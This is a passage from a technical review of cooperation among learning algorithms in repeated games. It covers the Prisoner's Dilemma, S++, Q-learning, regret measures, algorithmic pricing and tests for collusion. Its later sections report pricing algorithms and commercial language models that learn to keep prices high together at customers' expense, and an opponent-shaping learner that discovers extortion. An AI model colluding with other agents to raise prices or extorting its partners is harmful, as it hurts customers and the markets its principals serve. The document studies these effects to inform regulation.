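Fictitious play defects because defection is the best reply to any record of past moves. Model-based learning instead estimates how the opponent responds to each outcome of the previous round, then calculates the best long-term reply, with occasional random exploration. It can therefore discover that some opponents reward cooperation, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report that it quickly learns to play well against strategies that lead the other player towards a deal. When it plays its own copy, neither player leads the other in this way, so both defect.

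### How S++ works

S++ is named after an older algorithm, S, which "satisfices", meaning that it looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. According to *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), S++ uses the payoff table to compute a set of experts before play starts. Some are leaders, which propose an outcome and push the other player towards it, and others are followers. The set also includes a simple learning algorithm.

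S++ then repeats a cycle:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff that the expert could achieve.
2. It discards experts whose potential is below its current aspiration level, *α*.
3. It selects one of the remaining experts by the satisficing rule and follows it for *m* rounds.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards *R*, the average payoff it has just received:

*α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R*

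The learning rate *λ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *λᵐ* is 0.9, both copies start with an aspiration level of 0.8, and their attempts to exploit each other lead to mutual defection. Each earns 0.2, so each copy's aspiration level falls to 0.74 after one cycle and to 0.594 after four. An expert that aims for mutual cooperation has a potential of 0.6, so it now passes the test. If both copies select such an expert, each earns 0.6 and their aspiration levels rise towards 0.6. An expert that could earn only 0.2 remains excluded.

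During mutual cooperation, an algorithm that minimises external regret counts the 0.4 that defection would have added in each round as regret. S++ instead compares its payoff with its aspiration level, so once it earns 0.6 it has little reason to change. Like Manipulator and LAFF, S++ can cooperate because its designers supplied suitable strategies in advance.

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms on 144 types of two-player game. They ranked the algorithms on six measures of performance at three game lengths (100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds), so each algorithm received 18 ranks. Some of the results were:

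| Algorithm | Best rank | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 2 | 3.7 | 8 |
| EEE, an experts algorithm from de Farias and Megiddo | 2 | 9.1 | 14 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 8 | 15.3 | 23 |
| Exp3 | 6 | 17.2 | 25 |
| Random play | 23 | 24.4 | 25 |

These ranks cover many games and partners, so they don't measure cooperation between copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Generous tit-for-tat does well in that game but poorly in many others. The experts alone don't explain the success of S++. Crandall and colleagues gave the same experts to Exp3 and EEE, and both did well with far fewer combinations of game and partner. They attribute part of the difference to what they call loyalty, meaning that S++ rarely abandons mutual cooperation once it is established.

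### Comparison with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also recruited 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, to play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game lasted at least 50 rounds. Participants did not know when a game would end or whether their partner was a person or a program. They received between $5 and $15, depending on their results.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of S++ earned more than two people, who often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both. In Chicken, where each player prefers that the other give way, the copies first tried to exploit each other and sometimes took more than 50 rounds to cooperate. S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues caution that they tested only a few games and that framing, time pressure and random noise strongly affect how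 people play.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++ to make S#. S# chooses from a fixed set of phrases to propose plans, make threats or comment on the last round. It also uses its partner's proposals to narrow its choice of experts. Three studies involved 220 people and 472 games. Without messages, people rarely established cooperation with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pairing.

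Two copies of S# still cooperated much more than two people. Many people abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs. A sizeable share also broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S# if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that even without messages, S# cooperates substantially more with similar machines than with people. Success between copies is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will cooperate with other partners.

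### Stag Hunt and repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues tested their local-regret algorithm, a simplified way to minimise repeated policy regret, on the Stag Hunt game. Each player gets 1.0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. Both players used the algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01, and their strategies could depend on the last one, two or three rounds. Over 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each, with random starting strategies, the players reached the better equilibrium more often.

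To judge whether memory helps, we can compare these results with those of players without memory. Each such player has only a probability of hunting stag, and moves it in whichever direction raises the expected payoff. By our calculation, the players end up hunting stag if their starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3. With uniformly random starting points, this happens in 2/9 of runs, or about 22%, and the average final payoff is about 0.61.

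A player whose partner hunts stag earns most by hunting stag too, so the experiment doesn't test whether the algorithm can overcome a temptation to defect. Liu and colleagues report no experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their proof about two tit-for-tat players does not show that any learner would adopt tit-for-tat.

### Differences in learning rate

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates the Prisoner's Dilemma with 2,500 learners. Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities: *p*, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and *q*, the chance of cooperating after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. At each step, every learner adjusts its *p* and *q* in the direction that would most increase its own average long-run payoff against the whole population. This calculation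 includes how the others would react but assumes that their strategies stay the same.

In this version of the game, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. Let *x₁* and *x₂* be how often two players cooperate in the long run. The second player cooperates with probability *q₂* after a defection, and cooperation raises this probability by *r₂* = *p₂* − *q₂*. It follows that

*x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁*

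The first player's payoff is *bx₂* − *cx₁*, so each additional unit of cooperation changes it by *br₂* − *c*. Cooperating more raises the payoff only if *r₂* is greater than *c*/*b*. Wolfe and Plotkin mostly used *c*/*b* = 1/2, so the other player's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after the first player cooperates than after the first player defects.

The learners started with random strategies, so on average they did not reward cooperation. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, every learner ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population instead approached generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and, in this case, forgives about half of all defections. The payoffs were then close to the best possible for the group.

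The outcomes differed because of the slow learners. In both populations, forgiveness soon collapsed, and most learners also became less likely to return cooperation. But some slow learners had started with a high *p* and had not yet lowered it much. Once *q* was close to zero throughout the population, these learners rewarded cooperation enough that others gained by cooperating with them. As more learners raised *p*, cooperation became worthwhile for the rest.

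Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that had reached this stage with varied rates still became cooperative when they then made all the rates equal and low enough. Switching from equal to varied rates did not make a population cooperative. They also disturbed populations that had already reached generous tit-for-tat, 500 times with varied rates and 500 times with equal rates. Populations with varied rates always recovered, and those with equal rates never did.

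The result does not carry over directly to two copies, because copies have the same learning rate, and the learners with equal rates all defected. With only 10 learners, varied rates gave mixed results, and cooperation was often rare. Small random errors in the updates also led a large population with equal rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair with such errors still ended in mutual defection. The threshold *c*/*b* doesn't apply to our payoff table, where the cost of cooperating depends on the other player's move.

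### Q-learning

Q-learning algorithms have no general regret guarantee, but some cooperate with their copies. The simplest version keeps a value for each action and moves that value part of the way towards each payoff the action earns. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out the long-run behaviour of two such learners as exploration becomes very rare.

With epsilon-greedy exploration, the learners end up defecting. Two defectors can discover the benefit of mutual cooperation only if both explore in the same round, but mutual cooperation can break down after only one explores. If each independently explores in 1% of rounds, both explore in 0.01% of rounds, and the ratio between these rates grows as exploration becomes rarer.

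With logit exploration, a learner explores less often when the other action's value is much lower. Cooperation can then last longer than defection if the learning rate is high and mutual defection pays poorly. For our payoff table, which is exactly on the boundary, Dolgopolov's formula gives defection at learning rates below 1/3 and allows either outcome at higher rates. A slightly lower payoff for mutual defection would favour cooperation at those higher rates.

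Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study learners that remember the previous round. They prove that these learners can learn Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The two players share one table of values, and the initial values must be optimistic, meaning higher than the payoffs that defection produces.

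Without exploration, the players start by defecting in every round. The value of defecting after mutual defection eventually falls below the optimistic value of cooperating, so they try cooperation. At first they defect again in the next round, and they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Eventually the value of defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below the value of cooperating, and from then on they cooperate. Because they share a table and make no random choices, they always make the same move, as copies with shared random draws do. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to players that explore, if both the exploration rate and the learning rate are small enough.

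This theorem does not apply to our payoff table. Pavlov punishes a defection for one round and then returns to cooperation. With our payoffs, a defector gains 0.4 at once and loses 0.4 in the next round. Since Q-learning gives future payoffs less weight than present ones, the punishment is always slightly too weak to deter defection. Other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a defector gains less or mutual defection gives a lower payoff, satisfy the theorem's condition.

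### Learners that anticipate learning

Opponent-shaping algorithms take into account how their moves will change what the other player learns. Policy regret also accounts for the other player's reactions, but these algorithms predict those reactions to choose their next update. The first well-known example is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which uses a model of the opponent's next update to compute its own.

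Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that independently trained learners kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers. A later algorithm, M-FOS, learned to influence opponents without an explicit model of them and discovered extortion strategies, in which a player gives its opponent a reason to cooperate but keeps most of the benefit. Algorithms that shape an opponent's learning can therefore produce either fair cooperation or the kind of bullying that LAFF's designers tried to deter.

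### Comparison with the proofs

The proofs allow two copies with low policy regret to cooperate or to defect, and the simulations with our payoff table include an example of each. Fictitious play defects regardless of what its opponent does. Constant cooperation would earn nothing against it, and constant defection would earn 0.2, the same as each copy gets. Two copies of it therefore have no policy regret.

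Two copies of S++ probably also have low policy regret, although they earn three times as much. Crandall and colleagues describe S++ as limiting its losses in the worst case. If it earns close to 0.2 per round against a constant defector, it must defect in nearly every round, because cooperating would earn 0. A player who switched to constant defection against S++ would then also earn only about 0.2 per round in the long run, much less than the 0.6 from mutual cooperation. Each copy's external regret is still 0.4 per round, so S++ cannot have the external-regret guarantee that makes Hedge and Exp3 defect.

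The other simulations are less direct tests because they report payoffs, strategies or rates of cooperation instead of regret. Follow-or-Explore defects against its copy, which agrees with the proofs but does not test the algorithm's guarantee, which is vacuous after 20,000 rounds. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners consider their opponents' reactions, but those with equal learning rates all defect. This fits the earlier finding that considering reactions is not enough to produce cooperation if opponents do not reward it.

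The most informative missing experiment is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of Liu and colleagues' long-run-frequency algorithm. Of their three algorithms, it is the only one whose conditions allow cooperation in that game.

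## Evidence from pricing algorithms and language models

Two sellers that run the same pricing algorithm can learn to charge more than the competitive price. When simulated sellers settle on steady high prices, each could have earned more by undercutting the other's recorded prices, so their external regret is high. Economists have therefore proposed a stricter form of external regret as a test for collusion.

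### Price competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulate two sellers with no production costs. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 0.48 − 0.9*p* + 0.6*r* units. If each maximises its own profit, both charge 0.40, which is the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round). If they maximise their joint profit, both charge 0.80. With only these two prices to choose from, we calculate the following profits, with the row seller's first:

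| | Rival charges 0.80 | Rival charges 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 0.80** | 0.192, 0.192 | 0, 0.240 |
| **Charge 0.40** | 0.240, 0 | 0.144, 0.144 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperation. Cooperation harms the sellers' customers, who buy a third less and spend a third more in total when both sellers charge 0.80 instead of 0.40. Competition authorities therefore want the sellers to defect and charge the lower price.

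If two sellers settle on constant prices and neither has external regret, each price is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the constant prices are not an equilibrium, at least one seller's external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Q-learning and punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulate two Q-learning algorithms selling similar products. Each chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it stores a value for each price after each of the 225 possible price pairs. These values include future profits, discounted by 5% per period. The algorithms explore by choosing prices at random, less often as the session goes on. A session ends when neither algorithm's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods. At mid-range settings,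 sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average.

Calvano and colleagues measure profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Across their settings for learning and exploration, two sellers averaged between 70% and 90%. At one representative setting, the average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the algorithms had no memory or gave no weight to future profits, their profits were only modestly above the competitive level.

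Calvano and colleagues do not report external regret, but we can calculate it for one common outcome, in which both sellers charge 1.78 and each earns about 0.323 per period. If its rival kept charging 1.78, a seller could earn 0.355 per period, or 10% more, by charging about 1.60, so external regret grows linearly with the number of periods. In the simulation the rival did react, and a one-period cut from 1.78 lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3–4%.

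They do report how much each algorithm loses by not playing the best response to its rival's final strategy. At the representative setting, the average loss was 0.2%. This measure resembles repeated policy regret, because it holds the rival's strategy fixed but lets the rival's prices react. After learning, these sellers are therefore much like two tit-for-tat players. They have high external regret, but they could gain almost nothing by changing strategy once the rival's reaction is taken into account.

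Other researchers doubt how general the result is. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who found too little evidence that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. The result also comes from a setting where sellers change prices at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information the algorithms use to set them.

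### Learning from prices not charged

Algorithms can reach high prices without punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studies algorithms that have no memory of past prices and ignore future profits, so they cannot learn to punish. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 2 per unit. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and pay at most 10. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, because sellers can only choose prices about 0.10 apart.

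Each algorithm keeps one value per price and always charges the price with the highest value. The starting values exceed any possible profit, which makes the algorithms try many prices before they settle. Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Median final price | Periods until all runs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-only | 8.34 | about 4,600 |
| Full | 2.13 | about 105 |

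With payoff-only feedback, a seller whose rival undercuts it earns nothing and lowers its estimated value for the price it charged. It updates that estimate only when it charges the same price again, so the estimate stays low even if the rival later raises its own price. Eventually both sellers choose the same price and split the market. If the profit keeps that price's estimated value above the outdated estimates for other prices, neither seller changes its price again. The lowest price at which the sellers settled in this way was 5.06.

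At a price of 8.34, each seller earns 3.17 per period. A seller that undercut by one step would earn about 6.24, so external regret is about 3.1 per period, almost as much as the seller earns. With full feedback, both sellers reach a Nash equilibrium and external regret stops growing.

Payoff-only feedback does not have to lead to high prices. Exp3 has the same feedback, but it keeps trying every price and corrects its payoff estimates for how rarely it charges each one. Asker and colleagues found that adding random experiments to their algorithm lowered prices only somewhat. Prices fell much more when they built in the fact that customers buy less at higher prices, which let the algorithm revise its values for some prices it had not charged.

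Even with full feedback, prices rose above the competitive level when the algorithms remembered the last prices and gave weight to future profits. The increase was smaller than with payoff-only feedback.

### Correlated price experiments

The sellers in Hansen and colleagues' simulation cannot see each other's prices. Each runs UCB ("upper confidence bound"), an algorithm that treats every price as a slot machine with a fixed average payout. In round *t* it charges the price with the highest value of

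*average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)*

where *n* is the number of times it has charged that price. The second term favours prices it has rarely tried. UCB has low regret when the average payouts really are fixed, but here they depend on a rival that is also learning.

The main simulations use a refined version of this rule, 91 prices and 2 million periods, with random noise added to each profit. Hansen and colleagues compare each seller's profit at the end with the best it could have earned if the rival's distribution of prices had stayed the same. This is external regret expressed as a percentage:

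| Range of the noise | Median price | Share of best possible profit |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0.47 | 95% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.64 | 89% |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.70 | 83% |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.75 | 81% |

When there is little noise, the sellers charge nearly the joint-profit price of 0.80 and forgo 19% of the best possible profit, so their external regret is high.

Hansen and colleagues prove that this happens with two prices and no noise. With the profits in the first table, if both sellers try the same price in round 1, UCB makes each try the other price in round 2, and both have then recorded 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they start with different prices, they also switch in round 2, and both have then recorded 0 for the high price and 0.240 for the low one. Either way their records are identical, so they make the same choice in every later round. From then on, the high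 price always earns 0.192 and the low price 0.144, so the share of rounds with the low price tends to zero.

The sellers thus behave like copies with shared random draws, although they share only the algorithm. As in that case, policy regret is negative. If one seller had always charged 0.40, the other would have learned to do the same, and the first would have earned about 0.144 per round. If it had always charged 0.80, the other would have undercut it, and it would have earned almost nothing. Both are less than the 0.192 that the sellers actually earn.

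Noise in the profits makes the sellers' records differ, so their prices stop matching. The same happens when each seller experiments independently at random. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with an algorithm that charges a random price 1% of the time, prices fell to 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

### High prices with low external regret

If both sellers have low external regret, the counting proof rules out lasting high prices when there are only two possible prices, but not when there are more. For example, suppose customers pay up to 4, production costs nothing and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Two sellers match each other's price in every round, charging 1 in half the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter. The average price is 2, and each seller earns an average of 1 per round.

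No fixed price would have earned more. A price just below 1 wins every sale but earns slightly less than 1 per round. A price just below 2 wins half the rounds, and a price just below 4 wins a quarter, so each also averages slightly less than 1. Neither seller has external regret, although competition would have driven the price close to zero. Swap regret, however, is about 1 per round, because a seller could have doubled its profit by replacing each price with one just below it.

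Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove a similar result in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. In a version of Calvano and colleagues' market where customers must buy from one of the two sellers, some algorithms with low external regret reach arbitrarily high prices. But when Nisan and Zerah ran Hedge and another standard low-regret algorithm in the original market, prices converged to the competitive level.

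They explain the difference with a property called domination avoidance. A learner with this property almost never chooses an action that has done worse than some other action in nearly every past round. The highest prices do worse than a lower price whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon them. The next-highest prices then do worse than a lower price against any price the rival still charges, so the sellers abandon those too. This continues until both charge close to the competitive price. Hedge, Exp3 and all algorithms with low swap regret are domination-avoiding.

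Memory alone does not change the result. A seller that runs a separate copy of Hedge for each pair of previous prices still ends up pricing competitively. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms avoid competitive pricing because they take future profits into account, so they can keep charging a price that earns less now if it prevents a price war later.

The proof requires both sellers to avoid dominated prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that runs an algorithm such as Exp3. Both sellers charge high prices for a constant share of the rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both have low external regret.

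### Regret as a test for collusion

In the United States, courts generally require evidence of an explicit agreement before finding sellers guilty of collusion. Sellers whose algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating may therefore be breaking no law. Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every pricing algorithm be required to pass a statistical test for low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. A seller can pass the test no matter what its rivals do, because some algorithms achieve low swap regret against any opponent.

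The regulator works from the seller's log, which lists each price, the resulting sales and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. To estimate what another price would have earned, the regulator uses the same correction as Exp3, which gives more weight to results from rarely chosen actions. The original test requires the seller to have some chance of charging every price in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never had a chance of charging.

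The test holds the rival's prices fixed, so it penalises the reciprocity that gives two tit-for-tat players low policy regret. The penalty is intentional. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the test as a way to identify sellers whose algorithms either make statistical mistakes or learn strategies like tit-for-tat.

The test is weaker if the regulator does not know the seller's costs. A high price looks competitive if costs are high, and a seller passes if its regret is low at any plausible cost. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, it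 would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test that needs more access. The auditor freezes the sellers' algorithms, records what each would charge after every possible pair of prices, and maps how prices would move from one pair to the next. In simulations with Q-learning, some features of this map were strongly correlated with collusive profits. Unlike a sales log, such a test can reveal how the algorithms would react to prices that nobody charged.

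### When only one seller has low regret

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) argues that high prices can arise even if one seller has low regret and the other never reacts to anything. In a small example of our own, customers pay up to 1.00, costs are zero and the cheaper seller gets every sale. One seller tosses a coin each round to choose between charging 0.49 and 1.00, and the other runs a low-regret algorithm.

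The learner can charge 0.48 and always sell, or charge 0.99 and sell half the time, which earns 0.495 on average, so it learns to charge 0.99. The coin-tossing seller then sells whenever it charges 0.49 and earns 0.245 on average. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although neither seller threatens the other and the learner has no external regret.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this works against any low-regret algorithm. If the second seller does at least as well as it would with random prices, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. If the learner has low swap regret, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by changing its algorithm. When both sellers instead run algorithms such as Hedge, prices in this kind of market converge to the competitive level.

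Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to take part, and here the learner is responding to the demand it faces while only the other seller prices non-competitively. Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell whether that seller is manipulating the market or just pricing naively, and concludes that regulation must cover both.

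The two sides also disagree about which kind of optimisation is reasonable. Our coin-tossing seller has an external regret of about 0.735 per round, since it could have charged 0.98 against the learner's recorded price of 0.99. Its policy regret is negative, because the learner would have undercut almost any fixed price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues regard such a seller as sensibly maximising its revenue, whereas Hartline sees optimising over the whole repeated game as the behaviour that regulators need to curb.

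Laws that try to stop algorithms from exchanging information are also in dispute. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that in some games, learners with low swap regret inevitably produce patterns of play that contain useful information. They argue that rules requiring algorithms to be independent, including laws that California and New York passed in 2025, could therefore exclude algorithms that price competitively.

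### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that suggested adoption, and found most of them around the time the software became available. A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margins, so the researchers used adoption by its brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

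Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, according to the December 2020 version. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. We would expect this if two algorithms learn to keep prices high together. If the software only estimated demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

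The study's data on prices and margins cannot show which regret the software minimises, if any. Calculating external regret would require a station's costs and its sales at prices it did not charge, and policy regret would also require its rival's responses to those prices. Learned punishment, outdated estimates and correlated experiments could each produce margins that rise only when both stations adopt the software. The two stations may also have used different software.

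### Language models

A language model has usually finished training before it starts to play, so its weights stay fixed during a match and it can adapt only by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. If two instances of a model cooperate, they may have learned to do so during the match, or they may be following a habit from training.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tests whether the regret of pre-trained models grows more slowly than the number of rounds, in single-player problems and in repeated games. It identifies cases where regret grows linearly, so these models have no general low-regret guarantee. It also proposes a training method that penalises regret directly. If such training guaranteed low external regret against every opponent, the counting proof would apply, and two copies would nearly always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

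Nisan and Zerah report that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that commercial language models can also keep prices high, through collusion similar to that of Calvano and colleagues' algorithms. If such models settle on constant prices above the competitive level, at least one has linear external regret, whatever the reason for its choices.

Hartline and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Q-learning, UCB and language models can all reach high prices much sooner if they start from pre-trained strategies. Learning that seems to happen quickly during a match may therefore have begun before it.

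It is harder to tell whether a model learns from its payoffs during play. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator that fines sellers according to the expected damage to customers. The fines were largest relative to profits while prices stayed above the competitive level, and they shrank as prices fell back. The models may have lowered prices in response to the fines, but fines based on damage shrink whenever prices fall.

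Experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma could separate the two explanations by pairing a model with a constant defector. With our usual payoffs, a model that cooperates purely from habit would earn nothing in 100 rounds and have an external regret of 20, while a model that learns from its payoffs would mostly stop cooperating. A match between two cooperating instances would not be enough, because their external regret is the same whether they cooperate from habit or because they have learned to. The experimenter should also rename the actions and change the payoffs, because a model may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data and play tit-for-tat without learning anything during the match.

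Policy regret is easier to measure for language models than for petrol stations, because an experimenter can rerun the match with one instance defecting in every round while the other starts afresh and responds as it normally would. If the defector averages more than 0.6 over many matches, the instances that cooperated had positive policy regret. They would have done worse by always defecting if the average is below 0.6. The two instances also need separate random draws, since identical prompts with no randomness could make them choose the same action every time.
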